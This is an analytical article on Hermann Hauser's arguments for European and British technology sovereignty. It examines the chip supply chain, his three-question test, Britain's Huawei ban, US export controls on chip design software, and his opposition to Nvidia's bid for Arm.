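# Hermann Hauser's case for European technological and AI sovereignty

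## Hermann Hauser and how a computer chip is made

Hermann Hauser is an Austrian-born physicist, entrepreneur and investor who has spent most of his career in Cambridge, England. He came from Vienna to do a doctorate at Cambridge University's Cavendish Laboratory, and in 1978 he and Chris Curry founded Acorn Computers, an early maker of home and school computers. Acorn's engineers designed their own processor, and in 1990 Hauser helped spin that work off into a separate company, Arm. In 1997 he and Anne Glover founded Amadeus Capital Partners, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. Since 2020 he has argued in essays, letters and interviews for what he calls technology sovereignty. By this he means that Europe, including Britain, should either have the technologies it needs or have access to them that no other state can cut off.

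Most reporters call Hauser Arm's co-founder, and he signs himself as one of its founders, but he was no longer running Acorn when Arm was founded. The Italian firm Olivetti had taken control of Acorn in 1985, and by 1990 Hauser had his own start-up, which was planning a portable computer around Arm's processor. Apple put $1.5m into Arm for 43% of the shares and later sold them for $800m, according to Sifted's interview with Hauser, *'We’re responsible for the survival of Apple'* (2024). He no longer has a role at Arm, so he campaigns about its ownership as an outsider.

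His advisory work has been mostly in Brussels. The European Innovation Council (EIC) is an EU body that funds start-ups and researchers who might found them. Before it existed, the European Commission named 15 advisers to help design it, and the Hungarian research office NKFIH listed Hauser among them. Science|Business' *One of Europe’s best-known tech investors explains the European Innovation Council* later described him as chair of the EIC's advisory group. The member list in Stockholm School of Economics' *Roberto Verganti at House of Innovation to European Innovation Council Advisory Board* shows that he became vice-chair of the EIC's pilot advisory board in 2019, with a European Commission mandate that ran to 31 May 2021. He then sat on the permanent board. The European Innovation Council's profile *Hermann Hauser* now lists him as "Former EIC Board Member, EIC Fund Board of Directors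 Member", without dates, so it is unclear whether he still helps to direct the fund, which takes stakes in start-ups. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* calls him a current adviser.

Hauser has a financial interest in some of what he recommends. Amadeus invests in European companies of the kind his proposed public funds would support, and he has backed more than 30 start-ups in Austria alone, according to Salzburg Summit's *Hermann Hauser*. In the summer of 2020 he cited Graphcore, a Bristol designer of AI chips, as a reason for ministers to champion British microprocessors. BBC's *Hermann Hauser*, which reported this, did not mention that he had invested in Graphcore. He also owns shares in Science|Business, a news service that reports his views. It disclosed this in a note under Science|Business' *Leading tech investor Hermann Hauser says Europe’s approach to technology sovereignty*.

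Hauser also had a financial interest in foreign takeovers, because venture investors profit when rich foreign buyers acquire their companies. Rules that made such sales harder would have cost him money. Amadeus led a 2004 funding round for Solexa, a British DNA-sequencing company, which Illumina of San Diego bought in 2007 for more than $600m. In 2011 Nvidia, the American chip company whose bid for Arm he would later fight, bought Icera, a Bristol modem designer he had backed.

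### From instruction set to AI model

Much of Hauser's argument depends on who could cut off which part of the chip supply, so this section follows a chip from the start. Nvidia, for example, sells AI systems that pair graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic, with a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software and supplies the graphics processors with work.

Each of these processors has an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers' tools translate every program into those commands, and a program translated for one instruction set will not run on a processor that uses another. Switching to a different instruction set means translating every program again, or rewriting it if the original code has been lost. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gives the example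 of Apple, which has switched three times, most recently to Arm. Nvidia uses Arm's instruction set for the general-purpose processor in its recent AI systems and a private one for the graphics processors. The main alternatives to Arm are x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD, and RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use without a licence fee.

The next step is to design the processor, which means deciding how many arithmetic units the chip has, where it keeps data and how its parts exchange that data. Some of Arm's customers license only the instruction set and design their own circuits, while others take a finished design and adapt it. Hauser expects major changes in processor design. In an August 2026 podcast interview with CNBC, reported in TNW's *Arm’s co-founder says AI will create more value than any revolution*, he said he had never expected AI to bring "a very fundamental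 change in the computer architecture". He named two possible changes, both meant to reduce the energy chips use to move data. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory, and photonic computing uses light. He compared their possible effect to the advances that let Arm challenge the established chipmakers.

Modern chips have too many transistors to draw by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processor has 208 billion. Engineers describe a chip in a specialised language, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a physical layout. The software also checks timing, heat and errors before production. Three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German owner but grew out of an Oregon company, Mentor Graphics, and still does much of its work in the United States. In his 2021 essay *The struggle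 for technology sovereignty in Europe*, Hauser writes that all chips used in Britain depend on American design software. TNW describes EDA as a small market with few suppliers, near the start of the chip supply chain.

The layout then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. Lithography machines project the pattern onto silicon wafers coated with light-sensitive material, layer after layer, while other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. The fab needs extreme-ultraviolet light for the finest layers, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading processors, and the fast memory beside them comes mainly from South Korea.

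An operator installs the finished chips by the thousand in a data centre, with enough power and cooling to run them. AI developers use them first to train a model and then to run it for customers over the internet. American firms lead at both of these last stages. Even Europe's locally owned data centres depend on imported processors. In *‘Getting control where we can’*, Gerut (2026) describes this difficulty, noting that Europe wants AI under its own control but most of the chips come from the US.

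| Stage | Main suppliers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | Arm (UK; majority owner SoftBank, Japan); Intel and AMD (US); RISC-V (open, with a Swiss-based association) |
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom (US); Arm (UK); Huawei (China) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German owner, largely US operations) |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for less advanced chips |
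| Fab | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US); SMIC (China). Memory: SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US); Alibaba (China); OVHcloud (France) |
| AI model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (US); DeepSeek, Alibaba (China); Mistral (France) |

Europe dominates only one stage, lithography. Arm is harder to assign to one country because it has its headquarters in Cambridge, a Japanese majority owner and a Nasdaq listing in New York. No country in the table, not even the United States, has its own companies at every stage. This supports a more modest aim than self-sufficiency, and *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, recommends that the EU make itself an indispensable partner in the chain.

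### Export controls

Export controls are laws that forbid the transfer of goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. A government can apply them at any stage in the table, because something crosses a border at each one, even if only a file.

The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Governments can also restrict software. In May 2025 the US government told the three design-software companies to stop sales to China without a licence, and it lifted the restriction in July. The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreigners make abroad with American tools, so a buyer may depend on American permission even if it buys nothing from an American company. Under this rule, the Taiwanese company TSMC stopped making advanced chips in Taiwan for the Chinese firm Huawei in 2020.

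How quickly a control takes effect depends on the stage it targets. A chip already in a data centre keeps working after its maker loses the right to sell more. A design team that loses its software can finish few new designs, though products already on sale are safe for a time. Access to an AI model that runs on someone else's servers can end the same day. The Euronews opinion piece *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) raises that last possibility in its headline. In TNW's account of the CNBC interview, Hauser's list of worrying dependencies ranges from AI models to chip design software, with the caveat that close cooperation with allies remains essential.

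### Where he has set out his views

Hauser's signed essays are the best evidence of what he thinks, since he chose the words and had room to define his terms. Of the two main essays, he wrote the 2021 one alone and the other, *The global race to achieve technology sovereignty* (Hauser and Nakib, 2022), with the investor Hazem Danny Nakib. Both contain his test of whether a country is sovereign in a technology, which consists of three questions about where the technology comes from. It is harder to tell whose ideas are whose in the joint essay. Its opening, an imagined American fleet in the English Channel, is plainly Hauser's because it is reused from the 2021 essay. Hauser and Nakib also name blockchain as one of four technologies of the future, which Hauser does not do in the earlier essay. That choice may owe as much to Nakib, whom the journal introduces as an expert in financial technology.

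Hauser wrote his letters to influence a particular sale, and they are looser with facts. In *The sale of British tech firms to foreign buyers*, a letter to The Times, Hauser (2016) wrote that Arm "sold 15 billion microchips last year". Arm actually sold designs to customers, who sold the chips.

In a reported interview, only the words in quotation marks are Hauser's. Computing's *Hermann Hauser* describes his "technology sovereignty circles" as the groups with the chip factories and 5G expertise that a modern economy needs. This greatly understates his definition in the joint essay, where a circle must be able to control access to all critical technologies, those without which a country's economy or government would stop working properly. The phrase "a technology colony of the U.S." is Hauser's, from the CNBC interview, but the remark that a tool you can buy today "is a dependency, not a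 purchase" is TNW's.

Recordings preserve his exact words and his answers to objections, at the price of precision, since he is speaking off the cuff. A conference programme establishes only that the organisers expected him and what the subject was. The main items, with those caveats, are these:

- 18 July 2016: remarks to the BBC on SoftBank's purchase of Arm, "a sad day for technology in Britain", which the University of Manchester (2016) quotes.
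- 19 July 2016: letter to The Times from Hauser on the same sale.
- Early August 2020: interview with BBC News, in which he calls a sale of Arm to Nvidia a disaster.
- 14 September 2020: BBC Radio 4 interview on the newly announced deal, the subject of Pratty (2020), in *Cofounder warns Arm takeover by Nvidia would be a “disaster”*.
- After the announcement: open letter urging the Prime Minister to block the sale, with a summary in Converge Digest.
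- 21 December 2020: podcast on Europe's lack of technology champions, The Interview's *Hermann Hauser* (2020); the BBC (2020) showed the television version, HARDtalk, the next day.
- March 2021: his signed essay, Project Syndicate's *The Struggle for Technology Sovereignty in Europe*.
- June 2022: talk to a conference of EIT Digital, an EU-funded innovation network, in Science|Business.
- July 2022: the joint essay by Hauser and Nakib.
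- July 2022: Guardian interview on sovereignty and Brexit, which Computing reports.
- September 2022: talk at Bloomberg's Technology Summit in London, in The Register (2022).
- May 2023: BBC Radio 4 interview on Arm's choice of New York for its share listing, in Peat (2023), in *British firm snubs London stock market, blaming ‘Brexit idiocy’*.
- 27 August 2024: interview with Sifted on money and management in European start-ups.
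- 8 October 2025: on-stage interview in the programme of Sifted's *Hermann Hauser*.
- 1 June 2026: panel on chips and data in the programme of Tech Europe's *Hermann Hauser*.
- 2026: discussion of European investors and deep tech at the South by Southwest festival in London, in Computer Weekly's *SXSW 26* (2026).
- August 2026: CNBC podcast interview, which TNW reports.

Two recordings are undated. PC Pro's *Interview with Dr Hermann Hauser, co-founder of Arm Holdings* is a podcast about the Nvidia bid. ESMT Berlin's *How Europe can protect itself from technological colonialism* is in German, and its topic list includes the three questions and "the illusion of self-sufficiency". The Financial Times is not included because no signed article by Hauser on the subject has been found there.

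In June 2022, Science|Business reported that Hauser was writing a book in New Zealand that would argue for access to critical technologies as a human right, with safeguards for those that also have military uses. It is unclear whether the book was published. The EIC and Tech Europe profiles for his 2026 appearances list his companies, degrees and honours but no book, which is weak evidence that it was not. He published the human-rights proposal within weeks of the report, in his essay with Nakib.

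## His essays: a three-question test for technological sovereignty

Hauser's argument in the 2021 essay starts from the claim that states once coerced others with armies and fleets, and can now do so by threatening to withhold a technology that the other side cannot replace. He cites as recent warnings the West's reliance on China for masks and protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic and Donald Trump's use of American technology and payment systems as weapons of foreign policy. In his view Britain overlooked the danger because it trusted its supply chains and regarded America as a reliable ally.

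His three questions identify the dependencies that make such threats possible. The first is whether a country produces the technology itself. If it doesn't, the second is whether it can get the technology from several sources. If it can't, the third is whether it has guaranteed, unfettered access for more than five years to suppliers in the one country that sells it, typically the United States or China. One yes is enough to pass the test, but a country that answers no to all three is open to coercion.

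In 2022 Hauser and Nakib tightened the question about alternative sources to specify "a number of independent countries". This is an improvement because three suppliers under one government's export law offer no more protection than one.

Hauser thinks only very large blocs can pass the test. In 2021 he argued that size decides trade negotiations, and that Britain has about 1% of the world's people, 2% of its output and almost no technology that it dominates worldwide. Britain cannot make everything itself, and he considered it too small to extract guarantees from the countries that make the rest, so he wanted it to work with the EU despite Brexit. By 2022 this had become the theory of technology sovereignty circles, in which only the US, China and Europe can control access to all critical technologies and every other country must join one of them. That would include Taiwan and South Korea,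 which make chips and memory that all three blocs buy. Hauser and Nakib give no evidence that Europe can control access to all critical technologies, and it plainly could not do so for chip design software. Hauser had been more cautious at a conference that June, where Science|Business reported him describing a race between the three to create such a circle.

### 5G, payments and chips

Hauser says that Britain lacks critical technologies in 5G, payment systems and semiconductors, and that it is unlikely to win guaranteed access to them on its own. He skips the second question, about alternative suppliers, which Britain passes for 5G on the wording of either essay. Britain had no large maker of 5G network equipment, but in 2020 it could buy from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland as well as from Huawei of China. Samsung, NEC and Fujitsu operated in fewer markets, according to the government's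 evidence in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020).

Payment systems are harder to judge because the term covers several things. Two American companies, Visa and Mastercard, handle nearly all British card payments, and no other country offers a substitute on that scale. But the Bank of England runs the system through which banks settle large payments with each other. Hauser doesn't say which of these he means when he writes that the United States controls the City of London's payment infrastructure. The joint essay makes the weaker claim that this control is indirect.

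For semiconductors, the answer depends on how far up the supply chain one looks. A British company can order chips from fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but switching between these countries does not remove its dependence on the same few design-software companies. Kleinhans (2022) explains this dependence in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*. Engineers design each chip for one manufacturing process at one fab. The fab gives the software companies its design rules and the physical characteristics of that process, and they build these into their programs so that engineers can simulate the chip before anyone makes it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA take more than 75% of world revenue from design software, and only they cover the whole design process for every type of chip.

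To catch this, a country would have to ask about alternative suppliers for every input, including software and machinery. Almost nothing in modern electronics would then pass, and Britain would fail on 5G after all, because Ericsson and Nokia need chips too.

The question about guarantees has a different weakness, because a government can go back on its word. Hauser does not say what kind of guarantee he would accept. A treaty is harder to abandon than a licence, but access to American chips usually depends on export rules that the US government can rewrite in days. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect three days later, with an exception for shipments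 to American-owned buyers if the exporter reports them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the five countries is under a US arms embargo. The department added the requirement because chips sold there might end up elsewhere.

### Britain's ban on Huawei

Hauser's main example of coercion is Britain's July 2020 decision to ban Huawei from its 5G networks. In the 2021 essay he writes that Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, pressured Boris Johnson and implied that the United States would otherwise stop sharing intelligence. Pompeo also "referred to" American control of the City's payments and to the American software needed for every chip used in Britain. In the 2022 essay Pompeo makes a request, and "both governments understood" that America had this power. What was close to an explicit threat in the first account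 is an inference by both sides in the second, and Hauser gives no date, document or witness for the stronger version.

Two months after the joint essay, Hauser again came close to the stronger version. At Bloomberg's Technology Summit in London, he said Trump had used chip design software as "a weapon to force other countries including Britain to do what he wants", according to The Register's *Arm founder says the UK has no chance of tech sovereignty*.

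There is public evidence for the threat about intelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Pompeo warns Britain* (2019) reported that Pompeo, visiting London in May 2019, said America would share information only over networks it was confident China did not control. He was more conciliatory on 30 January 2020, two days after Britain decided to let Huawei keep a limited role. *Pompeo says Huawei is a risk but U.S. will resolve differences* (James and Pitas, 2020) quotes him as "very confident" of a solution, and he added that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would remain.

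In both essays Hauser relies on a finding by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that Huawei's products were safe in non-critical parts of the network. This fairly summarises the position in January 2020, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advised operators to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of their networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. Hauser leaves out that the NCSC changed its advice that July.

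The reason was a new American sanction. On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's designs, if either the design software or the factory equipment relied on American technology. Even Huawei's old designs became unusable, because its engineers had created them with such software. The NCSC saw two ways for Huawei to keep supplying Britain within American law if the sanctions stayed in place. Huawei could rebuild its products around other companies' general-purpose processors, but the NCSC had seen too much of its poor software engineering to trust the result. Or Huawei and its partners could recreate the design tools and factory equipment without American technology, "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. The sanction also threatened the laboratory in Banbury that inspects Huawei equipment for the British government.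 Because the laboratory belonged to Huawei's UK subsidiary, the NCSC believed Huawei could no longer send it the affected products.

Ministers also presented the ban as a response to the sanctions in the UK government's press release of 14 July, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. The Culture Secretary told the Commons that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future Huawei equipment (Dowden, 2020, *Oliver Dowden*).

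However, the technical advice supported only half of the decision, the ban on buying new 5G equipment. The NCSC had also considered removing everything already installed, and concluded that the danger this posed to the networks far outweighed the risk of leaving the equipment in place. Ministers still ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. Dowden's explanation was that MPs had asked for such a commitment. He estimated that the January and July decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

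Accounts differ on how much American pressure mattered apart from the sanctions. *UK denies Trump influenced decision to ban China's Huawei from 5G networks* (Browne, 2020) reported that Trump said he had convinced Britain himself, which the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, denied. British officials had privately told Huawei that the pressure played a part, according to an Observer report cited in Bloomberg's *U.K. Told Huawei That U.S. Pressure Contributed to Ban*. The former business secretary Vince Cable said in 2022 that Britain acted "because the Americans told us we should do it" (Teletimes International, *UK banned Huawei because US told us to*), but he had left office in 2015 and had no part in the decision. The Defence Committee's conclusion that both geopolitics and technical considerations had shaped the policy fits the evidence best, since the NCSC had told the committee that cyber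 security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

The documented events make a better example for Hauser than the conversation he describes. Washington did use chip design software as a weapon, but against Huawei, and that changed British policy without any threat to Britain's own chips or payments. A country can therefore lose a supplier when another government cuts off something the supplier depends on. The ban on Huawei also left Britain with two main 5G suppliers, both from EU countries. That fits Hauser's idea of a European circle, though the NCSC warned that having only two makes national networks less resilient.

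### Export controls on China

Hauser thinks the sanctions on Huawei were a mistake for the United States as well. In the 2021 essay he calls them a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked America into the space race. China was outspending America on chips and had many times more engineers working on them, which left "no doubt that the country will rapidly end its dependence on America". China might then dominate the industry, and America would depend on it.

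He proposed reciprocity instead. Europe would help China develop its chip industry, and China would build fabs in Europe for European customers and share jointly developed intellectual property. His precedent is the Japanese car industry. The comparison is loose, because Japanese carmakers brought their own methods to Europe, whereas here much of the know-how would flow to China. A Chinese fab in Europe would also still need American software and equipment, so Washington could stop it from making advanced chips. European governments have also been uneasy about Chinese owners. The British government let Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, take over the country's largest chip plant, in Newport, then ordered it to sell in November 2022.

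More than five years after the essay, China has not ended its dependence. The clearest test came in May 2025, when the US Commerce Department required licences to supply chip design software to anyone in China or to Chinese military users anywhere, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The three big suppliers had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Siemens EDA's German ownership did not protect its Chinese customers. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) confirmed that Siemens received the department's letter on 23 May and restored full access only when the restrictions ended.

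That took about six weeks. American and Chinese officials negotiated in London in early June, and China's commerce ministry published details of an agreed framework on 27 June, according to Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). On 2 July Synopsys (2025) announced that the restrictions were lifted, effective immediately. TechSpot's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* reported that in return China eased its export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers elsewhere need.

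So China got its access back by withholding something America needed, while still depending on American software. Hauser's test has no question about the ability to retaliate, though a country that has it can answer no three times and still be fairly safe. He comes close to this point when he calls Arm a "valuable bargaining chip" for Britain, but he never adds bargaining power to the test.

The direction of his prediction has held up better than the speed. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova find that the United States still dominates design software, but that its market share is slowly declining as China and others build up their own. In *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, Hale (2026) describes a report with a conclusion much like Hauser's. But the American rule of November 2026 also restricts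 overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department aims to stop those companies from training advanced AI models on American chips, which suggests that the companies still want the chips.

There is a good case for the controls. Kleinhans argues that design software suits them well because chipmakers cannot do without it, few companies sell it and newcomers struggle to enter the market. The leading suppliers spend more than 35% of revenue on research, engineers dislike learning new tools, and fabs prefer to work with few partners. In 2022 Kleinhans expected Chinese companies to produce good tools for single design steps, but thought a Chinese alternative covering the whole process highly unlikely before 2030. If that is right, the controls can hold back Chinese chip design for years. Hauser does not weigh this benefit, which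 matters if the aim is to keep a military rival behind.

He also overstates Trump's role in China's ambitions. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, before Trump took office. Chinese customers also kept buying American design software after the Huawei sanctions. By Kleinhans's figures, Cadence and Synopsys each earned three times as much per quarter in China in early 2022 as in early 2017. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should keep them narrow and invest in its own innovation.

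### Two funds and a human right

Hauser's main remedy in 2021 is for Britain and the EU to set up a €100 billion Technology Sovereignty Fund together. He wants it to match $100 billion of American spending and to build alternatives to Chinese manufacturing and to American intellectual property, digital services and payments. He does not say over how many years Europe would spend the money, or who would choose the investments. eeNews Europe's *Tech firms call for €100 billion European sovereignty fund* reported that a group of European technology companies called for a fund of the same size. They wanted to mix state and private money.

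In *Struggling for Europe's technology sovereignty*, the physicist Gerhard Fasol, who had worked at the same laboratory bench in Cambridge as Hauser, welcomed the plan but thought it far too small. He wanted five, ten or more such funds, preferably with private investors behind them. He estimated that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, alone controlled about $391 billion, and that the state funds of Singapore and Norway held $715 billion and $1,327 billion. These comparisons make his case look stronger than it is, because Norway's fund invests national savings around the world for a return, and Son's total includes the full value of listed companies that have other shareholders. Fasol's stronger objection is that buying two or three companies worth as much as Arm would use up the whole €100 billion.

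Building new companies would cost less, at least in design software. The whole market, including ready-made circuit designs, had revenue of only $13 billion in 2021. But money alone would not get engineers to switch tools or get fabs to support a fourth supplier. Kleinhans recommends public support for open-source design tools, which could be used to design less advanced chips for cars, factories and medical devices. Hauser does not discuss this option in either essay, though it would give Europe a source of design tools that no government could easily cut off.

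In the 2022 essay, Hauser and Nakib ask for a British fund of at least £5 billion a year, less than 0.25% of national output, with private investors matching it. At that rate, the state would need about 17 years to invest the equivalent of €100 billion. The fund would take stakes in young companies and keep supporting them as they grew, because they think Britain is good at research and at starting companies but poor at scaling them. It would invest in AI, quantum computing, blockchain and synthetic biology. Blockchain might be relevant to payments, but nothing on the list would replace foreign 5G equipment or American chip design software, the dependencies Hauser uses to make his case.

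The British fund seems to conflict with Hauser's statement at the Bloomberg summit that September that there is "no chance in hell that Britain could ever become technologically sovereign", unless the fund has a smaller purpose. Hauser and Nakib accept that Britain cannot build every critical technology alone, and they write of sovereignty in "all, or at least some" of them. A few strong companies would give Britain something to offer its partners and bargain with. Their wish for companies "based and owned domestically" is harder to reconcile with a shared European circle, in which it should not matter whether the owner is in Cambridge or Munich.

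For the longer term, they propose a new human right of access to critical technologies, comparable to the rights to life, property and privacy. An international body like the United Nations would spread access, set common standards, arrange the sharing of intellectual property and regulate technologies with military uses. Countries would join by agreeing to shared values. But a human right belongs to everyone, including people whose governments reject those values, and a body that admits only like-minded states is closer to a club. Regulating military uses also requires someone to have the power to refuse access, and Hauser worries about Washington having that power.

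A year earlier, Hauser had wanted a different world order. In 2021 he called three independent sovereignties, for the US, China and Europe, the "only stable and equitable solution". In 2022 he treated the three circles as a stage on the way to a single one that everybody joins. His claim at the June 2022 conference that only Europe has a "scalable model" for welcoming other countries, while the US and China seek to dominate them, may link the two positions. Hauser and Nakib expect the US and China to join eventually for fear of being left behind, because they have only a fifth of the world's population. But they also produced more than two-fifths of the world's output in 2022, and most of the technologies that the other members would want came from them.

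## Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, US export law and RISC-V

Hauser first opposed a sale of Arm in July 2016, when the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered $32 billion for it, and he voted against the deal. He argued that Arm had $1 billion in cash and didn't need a buyer with a lot of debt. He also doubted that SoftBank would leave the company alone. "Some Japanese management will infiltrate it," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *ARM founder laments SoftBank takeover as 'loss to UK'*. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the staff within five years. Weeks after the Brexit referendum, the British government welcomed the sale as a vote of confidence.

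Son's promises were legally binding. Kahn (2020) reported in *Why Nvidia's purchase of Arm worries the U.K. tech sector* that Arm had close to 3,000 employees in Britain by September 2020, against a target of 3,500. By then Hauser accepted that Son had kept Arm's business model intact. He now gave a different reason for his vote, saying that Britain would find it much harder to protect Arm's independence once a foreigner owned it. This is a better argument than the one he made in 2016, because the next prospective buyer was one of Arm's own customers.

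### The campaign against Nvidia

On 13 September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion, more than half of it in Nvidia shares. The next morning Hauser told BBC Radio 4 that the sale was "an absolute disaster for Cambridge, the U.K., and Europe". He told Reuters that Arm was "the last European technology company with global relevance", according to Evertiq's *Nvidia / Arm deal dubbed as 'disaster' by Arm-cofounder*. This claim overlooked ASML.

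The same day he published an open letter to Boris Johnson, which Wallstreetcn's *ARM创始人发表公开信,呼吁英国政府救救ARM* reproduces in full. It makes three arguments.

Hauser's first objection was about jobs. Arm had thousands of employees in six British cities, and he expected Nvidia to move the headquarters to America and Britain to lose jobs and influence, as it had after Kraft bought the chocolate maker Cadbury. Nvidia promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and build an AI research centre there, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not commit to a specific number of jobs.

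Hauser's second argument is about neutrality. Arm sells licences to more than 500 companies, many of which compete with each other. They can all build on its designs because Arm has no reason to favour any of them, and Hauser calls it the "Switzerland of the semiconductor industry". As Arm's owner, Nvidia would have had such a reason. For example, Hauser wrote in a later letter that Nvidia was very unlikely to let Arm design a processor for data-centre servers that was good enough to beat Intel's and then license it to all of Nvidia's rivals.

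Hauser considers sovereignty his most important argument against the sale. Arm's technology was in more than 95% of mobile phones, which he thought gave Britain influence over Apple, Samsung and Huawei, and a "trade weapon" to bargain with. He argued that a sale would hand this weapon to the United States and make Britain a "vassal state". But this conflicts with his argument about neutrality. If Britain threatened to withhold Arm's designs, customers would have as much reason to look for another supplier as they would if Nvidia owned Arm.

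Hauser would have accepted the deal on three legally binding conditions: job guarantees, no preferential treatment for Nvidia, and a British exemption from American sanctions rules. He preferred that Arm be listed on the London Stock Exchange. The government would be the main investor, putting in £1–2 billion, and would receive a golden share, which would let it veto a later sale. It already held such shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems.

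At Nvidia's price, £1–2 billion would have bought roughly 3–6% of Arm, so most of the money would have had to come from elsewhere. Hauser later suggested Arm's licensees and British pension funds. Ministers could block a sale to Nvidia, but they couldn't force SoftBank to list Arm in London. Tech Monitor also complained that Hauser had not explained why Arm deserved more protection than other British companies. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has let ministers block or unwind takeovers on security grounds without owning any shares, which gives them much of what Hauser wanted from the golden share.

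That autumn Tom Tugendhat, chair of the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Hauser for his views. His reply, which the news site Reaction published, already contains the three-question test from his 2021 essay. Hauser says the answer to all three questions would be no if Nvidia took over Arm. His answer to the first question, whether Britain has the technology, is doubtful. Arm's engineers would still have been in Cambridge, at least to begin with, and its owner was already foreign. His answer makes sense only if having a technology means that no other government can decide who gets it, so his case depends on American law.

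### US export controls and sanctions

In the open letter, Hauser warned that Arm and the British companies that used its designs would have to comply with "OFAC regulations", so the decision about whom Arm could sell to would be made "in the White House and not in Downing Street". Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, replied that American export restrictions depended on where a technology was designed and licensed, not on the owner's nationality. He said most of Arm's technology came from outside the United States. Huang also said that the purchase would not change the legal position.

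They were talking about different laws. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions against particular countries, companies and people. The Commerce Department sets export controls on commercial technology.

The Commerce Department's rules mostly follow the product. They cover:

- goods, software and know-how that are in the United States or originated there;
- foreign products that contain enough controlled American content, which for most destinations, including China, means more than 25% of their value;
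- some foreign products that companies make with American software or equipment, as in the rule against Huawei.

None of these depends on who owns the maker. Segars was right that Nvidia's purchase of Arm would not have changed the legal status of a processor Arm had already designed in Cambridge.

Arm had recent experience of these rules. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei, Arm told its staff to suspend work with the company. VentureBeat's *How RISC-V is creating a globally neutral open source processor architecture* mentions that Arm then had to find out whether the technology it licensed to Huawei was American. American law disrupted the business of this Japanese-owned British company for months. That October, Arm concluded that its current and next-generation architectures were British in origin, so it continued to supply Huawei.

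OFAC's sanctions mostly bind American citizens and residents, and companies organised under American law. Most programmes do not directly bind a British subsidiary, because it is a separate company. The exceptions are Cuba and Iran, where the rules extend to foreign companies that Americans own or control, so Arm would have had to stop any dealings with either country once Nvidia owned it. Under other programmes, Nvidia's American managers could not have approved or assisted business by Arm that Nvidia itself was forbidden to do. But Hauser's main worry was China, and OFAC had no general ban on trade with China. British manufacturers would not have become subject to sanctions law merely because they bought designs from an American-owned supplier.

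His letter to Tugendhat is more accurate. In it he explains how Arm's designs could come under "US export regulations". Nvidia planned to offer its graphics technology through Arm's licences, and Hauser expected its Silicon Valley engineers to contribute to Arm's processors. This, he wrote, would "contaminate" British designs with American technology. He is right that the law works this way, although a design would need an export licence only if it contained enough controlled US content, and the threshold depends on the destination country. Older British designs would have stayed free of American control, but customers who wanted the latest ones might have had to accept it.

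Hauser also changed his third condition. The open letter had demanded an exemption that only the American government could grant. He now asked for something Nvidia could at least promise, that American technology would not bring Arm's designs under US export rules. In 2021 Nvidia made a similar offer, saying it would create a British team to design processors for data centres and PCs, and keep Arm's plans for technology developed in Britain and Europe. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, thought the offer's five-year term "very short" and the promise hard to enforce (CMA, 2021).

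Arm could also have brought its designs under US export law by giving more work to its American engineers. Hauser's argument is therefore about where Arm does its research, which a London listing would not have determined.

### Why the authorities opposed the deal

At first the British government seemed unlikely to intervene. *The sale of Arm is a test case for silicon nationalism* (Williams, 2020) reported that a senior official had told the BBC the government would not block the sale, and that another source had said an attempt to do so would be "four years too late". But in April 2021 the Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, intervened on national security grounds and asked the CMA to examine competition.

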